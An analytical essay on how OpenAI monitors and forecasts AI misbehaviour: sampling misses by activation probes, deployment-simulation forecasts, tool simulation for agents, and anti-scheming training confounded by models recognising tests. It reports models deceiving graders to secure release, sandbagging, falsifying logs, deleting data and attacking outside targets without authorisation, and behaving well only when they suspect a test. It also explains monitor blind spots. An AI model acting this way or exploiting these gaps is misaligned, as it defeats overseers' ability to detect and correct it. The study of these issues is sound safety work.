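OpenAI can check a random sample of the activity that its monitors let pass for misbehaviour they missed. The first layer of its system is a set of activation probes, simple classifiers that flag worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Flagged activity goes to a second layer, a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI also sends this second model a random 5 per cent of the unflagged activity, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

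Each unflagged case has a one-in-20 chance of entering the sample, so each missed failure found there represents about 20 missed failures. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions in a month. The probes flag 40,000 of them, and the reviewer confirms 180 as real failures. The reviewer also checks a random 48,000 of the other 960,000 sessions, and it finds three more failures. The company can then estimate that the probes missed 3 × 20 = 60 failures, and so caught about 180 out of 240, or 75 per cent. Without the sample, the company would not have known that the probes had missed any.

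The estimate is rough because it rests on three cases. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 175 missed failures, which puts the detection rate between 51 and 94 per cent. Even a sample with no failures would not have proved that there were none, because if the probes had missed 58, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁸) that all of them fell outside the sample. A single missed catastrophe has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside it, so the method is much better for measuring common failures than for finding a rare one.

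The estimate also depends on the reviewer. If the probes miss mainly subtle failures and the reviewer recognises only half of these, the true number of misses is closer to 120 and the detection rate is 60 per cent. People could check for this by reading some of the sampled sessions themselves.

OpenAI's sample also leaves out some of its most sensitive work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Random checks on the probes therefore won't show what the reviewer misses in that work. To find out, OpenAI would have to examine more thoroughly a random sample of the sessions the reviewer had cleared. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks but has published no detection rates.

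### The case for tests built from incidents

OpenAI makes a reasonable case for building tests from its own failures. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and failures from real use at least show what a model does on tasks of realistic kind and length. It also reports that improving a model's results on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour after deployment. In December, it similarly reported that models that scored better on a test tended to behave better in production.

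Proof of such a link would be very valuable, but OpenAI's July report gives no figures for it. The company had also changed the model's training, its monitoring and its users' controls at about the same time, and any of these could have made the model safer in use. To separate their effects, OpenAI could train two copies of a model, using the incident tests to help train only one, and compare how they behave under the same monitoring.

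In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Mowshowitz accepts that a developer can learn from failures in use if it looks for the underlying problem, but calls repeatedly patching the latest failure "sitting on a time bomb". In a test built from incidents, each patch can improve the score even if the tendency behind the failure remains.

After the August report, Mowshowitz agreed that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to production traffic, would have caught the Hugging Face incident, but objected to OpenAI describing such measures as reducing misalignment when they may only treat its symptoms. OpenAI's simulated test gives this objection some support, because if changing the instructions and surrounding software can cut a model's break-outs a hundredfold, undoing those changes can bring the break-outs back.

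Critics also doubted how thorough the investigation was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from either the models or OpenAI's employees. The accompanying blog post quotes short passages of the agents' reasoning, but outsiders would need to know which passage set off the alert in the replay. If the monitor reacted to an agent's plain admission that it was attacking a third party, it should catch other agents that are equally candid, but if it reacted to a detail specific to this incident, it may not catch the next one. The employees' reasoning matters just as much, because OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27.

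## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from past conversations

To test changes in a model's training, OpenAI has the unreleased model continue conversations that people held with the previous one, a method it calls deployment simulation. Replaying old logs can't test such changes, because the logs contain only what the old model did. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the model's behaviour in use. The forecasts predicted most of the large changes in these rates, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

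### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent real conversations between users and a released model. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to add up the expenses in an email and then, in a second message, to look up an exchange rate. OpenAI would keep both requests and the first answer, delete the second answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one.

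An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before, and graders count the known kinds. Each grader is an earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for recognising one kind. If a grader flags 30 replies in 100,000, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after the release. It freezes the forecasts and the grading instructions, and after the release it runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

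To test a safety change made in training, OpenAI can have the old and new models continue the same conversations, so that both face the same user requests, and compare how often each misbehaves. But successive models differ in many ways, so the comparison tests the new model as a whole. Testing the safety change alone would require two versions of a model that differ only in that change.

The method simulates only one reply, so no user reacts to the new model, and the earlier answers in the conversation come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The method also uses the same graders to measure forecasts and outcomes. If a grader detects only half of a model's lies, the forecast and the live rate might both come out at 50 per 100,000 when the true rate is 100. A close match therefore shows that the simulation resembles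 live use, but both rates could be wrong. Still, the test is much harder to pass than the academic pilot's replay, because its forecasts are checked against live conversations and can turn out wrong.

### Which forecasts came before the release

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

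The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but it preregistered those for GPT-5.4, recording the forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until April 21. The main analysis uses the new forecasts, which the team made without seeing the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, calls the forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the update.

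After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. Both corrections made their method look worse, but they published the results at all three stages. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against deliberately difficult prompts |
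|---|---|---|
| Registered before release (March 6) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after the simulation update (April 20) | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The update considerably improved the forecasts' results against the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

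### Predicting which way rates would move

OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one did, that may suggest it will misbehave more often in use. Williams and colleagues compared this method with deployment simulation for nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, or 27 cases. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

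The whole difference comes from five cases. Two concern help with violent crime, where the difficult prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. The other three concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without the extremism cases, the difficult prompts score seven out of ten, against nine out of ten for the other method. Counting these cases against the difficult prompts is fair, since a test that every model passes can't warn of anything, but a larger set of extremism prompts might have fixed the problem.

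Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, but Williams and colleagues present the 92 per cent as a result for GPT-5.4 in a forum post about the study. The simulation was right in all four cases, and the difficult prompts were right in two. Across all nine kinds of content for GPT-5.4, including those whose rates barely changed, each method was right seven times.

A developer can't know before the release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for all 27 cases are more useful for a release decision. Across those cases, predictions from the simulation were right 20 times (74 per cent) and those from the difficult prompts 16 times (59 per cent). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* leaves the 1.5 condition out of its list of key points, which gives the impression that the simulation predicts trends correctly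 92 per cent of the time.

Difficult prompts are likely to mislead because developers choose them for having made old models fail. They therefore reveal little about new weaknesses and don't show how often such prompts occur. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on an August update to ChatGPT, gives a recent example. In a test where another model plays a difficult user, the share of safe replies about self-harm fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous model to 90.1 per cent for the new one, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users.

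### No better than assuming no change

Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis was that their forecasts would beat a much simpler one, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The data did not support this (p = 0.6567). Here are some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
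| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that a common form of dishonesty would triple, which the simpler forecast could not have done. The last row shows the worst failure, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and anyone comparing it with GPT-5.2's live rate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear.

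The preregistered score measures how surprising the live count is under each forecast. If a forecast gives the probability p and graders flag K of N replies, the loss per reply is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N. For rare behaviour with a true rate θ, a wrong forecast adds about θ log(θ/p) − θ + p to the loss, so errors on common behaviours dominate. Forecasting 127 false facts instead of 322 added more to the simulation's loss than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI cares more about large ratios than about this score, and they report ratios in most of the paper.

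The simulation also has no clear advantage over repeating GPT-5.2's rates when errors are measured as ratios. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods, but the largest error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and five for the repeated rates. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Most of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

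The simulation is more useful where behaviour changes. Its forecasts were closer than the old rate to the new one for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Before the release, however, OpenAI would have had only the forecasts to go on. Eight of them differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of these were right about the direction of change. For the other three (harassment, false facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was a fall of at least a third but the rate rose, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test because it gives false reassurance.

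### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the rebuilt setting differs from the live one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one additional simulation. Call the new model X and the old one Y. Let r(X) be the live rate of some misbehaviour by X. Let r(X→Y) be its rate when X continues conversations from Y's time in use, which is the forecast, and r(X→X) its rate when X continues conversations from its own time in use. Multiplying and dividing by r(X→X) gives

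r(X→Y)/r(X) = [r(X→Y)/r(X→X)] × [r(X→X)/r(X)],

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log[r(X→Y)/r(X)] = log[r(X→Y)/r(X→X)] + log[r(X→X)/r(X)].

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right compares two simulations with the same model and setting, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. In the second term, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, and only the setting differs. Both terms also contain some random noise.

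Suppose the live rate is 40, the forecast is 10 and the additional simulation gives 16. The change in conversations multiplied the forecast by 10/16 = 0.625 and the setting multiplied it by 16/40 = 0.4, which together produce the fourfold underestimate. In logarithms, −1.39 = −0.47 − 0.92, so the setting accounts for about two thirds of the error. If changed conversations instead double the forecast and a poor setting halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

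For GPT-5.4, the setting caused the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what people will ask. But the finding covers only a few months in which people used ChatGPT in much the same way, and the conversations might matter more after a major new feature.

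OpenAI can calculate this split only after the release, when it has the new model's conversations. Before a release, it can scale the forecast by the ratio of the old model's live rate to its simulated rate, giving r(X→Y) × r(Y)/r(Y→Y). For harassment, GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0 and its simulated rate 37.6, so the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 would rise to 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. Across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, however, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens three and hardly changes two, evidently because the setting does not distort both models' behaviour equally.

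Improving the simulation has also made it harder to check. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the live results because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It could avoid this by keeping a working copy of each version of the simulation until it has scored that version's forecasts. In the same card, OpenAI reports that the median error from the setting alone was a factor of 1.5.

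### Simulating an agent's tools

Rebuilding the setting is hardest for agents. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each call may depend on files or servers that have since changed. To keep the unreleased model away from live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees.

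They gave this simulator four aids: the original session, so that it could return the same result for an identical command; a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands; a searchable database of real tool responses; and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge, also a language model, the real and simulated endings of a session side by side and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

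The result came partly from tuning, since the researchers adjusted the instructions of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In OpenAI's later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the rate was about 42 per cent, still fairly close to guessing. But a judge may miss differences that matter, and a believable response can still be wrong. If the simulator invents a successful login where the real server would have refused, the simulation can't show whether the agent would have tried to get around the refusal.

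A better check is to compare how often simulated and real agents misbehave. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the live rates. In July, OpenAI also reported that, in simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severe unauthorised actions than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI said its monitoring of employees' real use found an increase of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. However, OpenAI gives no figures for either increase, and the simulation drew partly on real sessions with an early version of the same model.

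### Whether models recognise the simulation

To check for evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test. It also labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

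The separate copy of the model relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the mistakes were mostly reasonable, since the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. This measures what a model can recognise when asked. To find out what it thinks about while working, the researchers searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of traditional alignment tests, depending on the type, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. On every measure, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

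A small average rate could still matter if models become suspicious in exactly the situations where they might do harm. A reader of Williams and colleagues' forum post asked about this, and one reply mentioned tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, which also occur in real use. Williams and colleagues note elsewhere that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so the situations that make models suspicious seem to overlap with those in which they misbehave.

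### A comparison of two models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to using the method to test a change in training. OpenAI had changed Astra's training, from choosing data to grading answers, to make the model respect restrictions and stay within its task. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks of OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged 73 severe actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a 53 per cent reduction.

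Because the counts are small, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is wide, at about 30 to 69 per cent if the flags are independent. It still excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the reduction. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, even though flags fell on average.

The risk that models recognise the test is a more serious concern here than it was with GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it noticed the simulation, though the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

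The monitor may also miss a larger share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's, because Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information. Suppose the monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's severe actions but only 60 per cent of Astra's. The true numbers would then be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 38 per cent instead of 53. The improvement would disappear only if the monitor caught Astra's severe actions at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which are visible without the reasoning, but it is more plausible for subtle deception. People could check by reviewing a random sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning or knowing which model took each action.

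### Repeating the test with public conversations

No outside group appears to have replicated the main study, and only another AI company would have comparable private conversations. Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models continue 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

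This is better than one might expect from such old material. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. The study also found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, so a new failure can show up even in conversations that predate it.

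The method did much worse for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those for other kinds, but an average error of only 3.6 times for all misaligned behaviour. These figures can't be on the same scale, so the 37 is best read as "far larger". Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0 times and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

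Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by their behaviour on WildChat. Eleven of these models appear in almost the same order in a ranking based on Anthropic's testing tool Petri. But both rankings come from tests, and nobody has checked the WildChat ranking against the other companies' live traffic. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour related models.

### Failures too rare to appear

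Even a perfect simulation can't show a failure that never occurs in the sample. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such failure would take about 30 million conversations. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count to avoid forecasts of zero. A sample of one million conversations would therefore give a rate five times too high if it contained no failures, and 15 times too high if it contained one.

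OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Its statement that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misbehaviour applies only to behaviours more common than about one in 35,000 replies, because OpenAI assumes the audit will detect a new behaviour only once it has occurred ten times. It's uncertain whether the audit is even that sensitive, because the evidence is a retrospective result about a single, fairly common behaviour: the audit would have discovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release.

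Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. For example, a failure might occur once in ten million conversations, with 90 per cent of cases in the 1 per cent of conversations that are risky. If OpenAI took half of its million conversations from this group, the chance of seeing at least one failure would rise from 9.5 to about 99 per cent. If all the failures lay outside the group it chose, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

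Some dangerous situations may not occur in past conversations. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of hacking skill, which a sample of users' chats or employees' coding tasks would not contain. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, the UK's AI Security Institute built such a situation by hand, a simulated hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work, only 34 of 54,218 tasks led to a severe flag. These results are compatible because the institute tested how Astra behaves in a rare situation, while OpenAI measured how often it misbehaves in common ones.

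## Training against covert behaviour, tested in invented scenarios

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that extra training had cut deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models about thirtyfold, measured mainly in invented scenarios. After the training, the models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and experiments with one of them, o3, showed that it deceives less when it thinks it is being tested. The training may therefore reduce deception less in ordinary use than it did in the tests.

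### Training models to recall rules against deception

The study was about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Hobbhahn (2025) explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that current models lack the coherent long-term goals needed for scheming, so the researchers counted covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. In one scenario, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself underperforming on purpose in an earlier test. The scenario indicated that an honest grade would keep o3 from being released. In rare cases, o3 concluded that nobody could read its reasoning and gave a false grade.

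The training method, deliberative alignment, starts from written rules that forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse openly if it can't do a task honestly. The researchers first had the models attempt training scenarios with the rules in front of them, and kept only the attempts in which a model acted honestly and cited the rules in its reasoning. They then trained the models to imitate these attempts with the rules removed, so that the models would learn to recall the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on similar scenarios. They scored only the models' actions in this step, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might have taught the models to hide their intentions.

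Each core training scenario combined a task with a conflicting rule. For example, a model might have to report last month's sales while a rule forbids it to open the sales file. The correct response was to refuse openly rather than break the rule in secret. Since a model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical scenarios in which it could resolve the conflict and finish the task honestly.

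The tests went beyond secret rule-breaking to cover sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating on tasks, in settings that ranged from software engineering to game theory. They comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, which different researchers had built independently of the training scenarios. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes several of them. One gives the model an impossible programming task to see whether it falsely claims to have finished. In another, the model has recorded readings that exceed a limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. Some scenarios push the model hard towards a particular goal, while others rely on whatever preferences it already has.

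A model could not pass these tests by memorising the training scenarios, so it had to learn something more general. Hobbhahn points out that this could be either honesty or a habit of being honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. The habit would carry over to other invented scenarios just as well as honesty would, but it would not carry over to real work.

### A thirtyfold fall in tests and a twofold fall on realistic data

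After training, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, a smaller model. The researchers counted only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed an unmistakable intention to deceive, and about six people spent several days reading the flagged cases to check this. But the training also changed the models' reasoning, so the count would exclude cases in which a trained model lied without writing down why. Hobbhahn roughly estimates, though, that a less strict count would double all the figures, leaving the proportional reduction about the same.

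The failures that remained were rare but serious. Sometimes a model reasoned as though it had never seen the rules, and sometimes it cited them and deceived anyway. In a few very rare cases it invented a rule, for instance claiming that the first principle required it to lie. The effect of the training also weakened slightly when the researchers trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of cases in which it cited the rules fell from 81.5 to 65.8 per cent.

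OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resemble real ones, including cases where ChatGPT might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. There, the training cut the rate of deception from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, a 55 per cent reduction, compared with about 97 per cent in the invented scenarios.

OpenAI warns that the two reductions are not directly comparable, because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand why the second is smaller. The models may have recognised fewer of the realistic conversations as tests, or false claims in an ordinary chat may have little in common with the secret rule-breaking the models had trained on. In either case, the 55 per cent reduction is the better guide to what users would have noticed.

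### How recognition can lower a measured rate

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research, 2025) reports that the share of cases in which o3 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent with the training. For o4-mini, it rose from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent. These counts exclude remarks that something might be a simulation, since models use that word loosely, so they are conservative.

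More recognition can make a model look safer even if its behaviour has not changed at all. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 10 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises a share r of all tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.01r + 0.10(1 − r) = 0.10 − 0.09r.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
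| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 1% |

If training raises the model's recognition of tests from 20 to 80 per cent, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2 to 2.8 per cent. The developer could accurately report this as a fall of two thirds in its tests. But in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the model would still misbehave 10 per cent of the time.

Recognition can even hide an increase in misbehaviour. If the same training also doubled misbehaviour in unrecognised situations, from 10 to 20 per cent, the measured rate would still fall from 8.2 to 4.8 per cent.

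Comparing only the tests that the model did not recognise would correct for this, but researchers usually know that a model recognised a test only if it says so in writing. Suppose the model mentions half of the tests it recognises. Among the tests where it mentions no recognition, misbehaviour would then appear to fall from 9 to 4 per cent, because after the training the model silently recognises most of them. Leaving out tests in which the model states its awareness, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, therefore removes only part of the bias.

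### How much of the improvement recognition could explain

Cases in which a model mentions being tested may differ in other ways from cases in which it doesn't, so comparing them can't show that the awareness changed its behaviour. The researchers therefore removed mentions of being tested from o3's reasoning and had the model continue, trying again until no trace of the idea was left. The rate of covert actions rose from 13 to 24 per cent. Inserting the idea into reasoning that lacked it lowered the rate from 24 to 18 per cent.

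These results show that awareness of being tested matters, but it doesn't always prevent deception. Apollo Research observed that o3 sometimes took the covert action even after correctly guessing what a test was for. The removal experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because the researchers discarded every continuation that returned to the subject of testing and may therefore have selected reasoning that was less careful in general.

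A rough calculation from the published figures shows that stated recognition alone explains very little of o3's improvement. The share of tests that o3 mentioned recognising rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Even if o3 never misbehaved in those tests, this rise would lower the overall rate of covert actions only from 13 to about 12.7 per cent. That accounts for 0.3 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate fell.

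Silent recognition could explain more of the improvement, but the experiments suggest a limit. The removal experiment implies that awareness cuts covert actions to 13/24, or 54 per cent, of their level without it. In the most extreme case, o3 would have recognised none of the tests before the training and all of them afterwards. Even then, if awareness had the same proportional effect in every scenario, it would lower the rate from 13 to about 7 per cent, leaving more than half of the improvement unexplained. With the smaller effect from the insertion experiment, the rate would fall only to about 9.8 per cent, leaving about three quarters unexplained.

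This calculation assumes that the training did not change how o3 responds when it recognises a test. That assumption may well be false, because the training could have taught o3 a habit of being honest in apparent tests, as Hobbhahn fears. If o3 had learned never to deceive in a test it recognised and was otherwise unchanged, recognition could in principle explain the whole improvement. But o3 would have had to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests while mentioning this in fewer than 5 per cent.

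The researchers also think recognition explains only part of the improvement. Hobbhahn says it very likely can't explain everything, and he told the podcaster Wiblin that its share was "probably more like the minority". Neither OpenAI nor Apollo gives a more exact figure. OpenAI expects models to deceive more often in realistic situations that don't make them suspicious, and Apollo concludes that the training as studied would not be enough for future models.

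### Recognition also grows without safety training

The anti-scheming training was not the main source of models' awareness of being tested. During an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve a model's abilities, the share of cases with explicit awareness in these tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Hobbhahn reports 54 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released soon after the study. Such differences in awareness can distort any comparison between an older model and a newer one. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes two versions of an open model that differ only because the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentions being in a test about twice as often.

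Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a wider category they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about graders or oversight that the scenario does not mention, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. They compared o3 near the end of its training for ability with the version that OpenAI released after alignment training. In the test with the falsified log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model became honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

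In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Awareness of being tested therefore does not always make a model look safer than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave badly because it realises its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

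### Whether invented scenarios can settle the matter

A critic could argue that invented scenarios can't show whether the training worked, however many are used, because a model that has become honest and one that has learned to spot tests would give the same answers in every scenario that looks like a test. Adding scenarios helps only if some of them don't look like tests, and researchers can't be sure which those are. The models' reasoning about testing is also hard to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, argues that a model sees only the text in front of it, and that any capable model will consider where that text came from. If a scenario is plainly artificial, noticing this shows little about the model's motives. One of the anti-scheming researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but agreed that the field's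 tools and concepts are crude.

The best reply to the critic is that a relative change across many varied scenarios is still informative. The 13 per cent doesn't measure how often o3 deceives its users, because the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt it. But the temptation was the same before and after the training, so it can't explain why the rate fell. Recognition of tests did change, but it would have to have risen enormously to explain a thirtyfold fall. Deception also fell by about half in the more realistic conversations. The training therefore probably had some real effect, although these results can't establish that the effect in actual use was anywhere near thirtyfold.

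Comparing the scenarios could provide a further check. If recognition caused most of the improvement, covert actions should have fallen most in the scenarios where recognition rose most, and hardly at all where the models suspected nothing. An equal fall in both groups would be good evidence of real change, although the comparison would be less reliable if models recognised some tests without saying so.

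*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) offers another defence of such tests. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, and users set the same kinds of tasks, the model will also be suspicious in use, so the test still represents how it behaves with users. This argument is sound for tests that closely copy real tasks, but it offers less support to the anti-scheming study, whose scenarios were deliberately unusual. In real use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies.

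### Awareness that models do not mention

Research in 2026 has made it clearer that counting a model's explicit statements of test awareness can show little. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for awareness inside six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model appeared to be dealing with a real user or being tested. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity as a direction along which to score other prompts. At each model's best-performing layer, the score correctly ranked a test prompt against one from a real conversation more than 70 per cent of the time.

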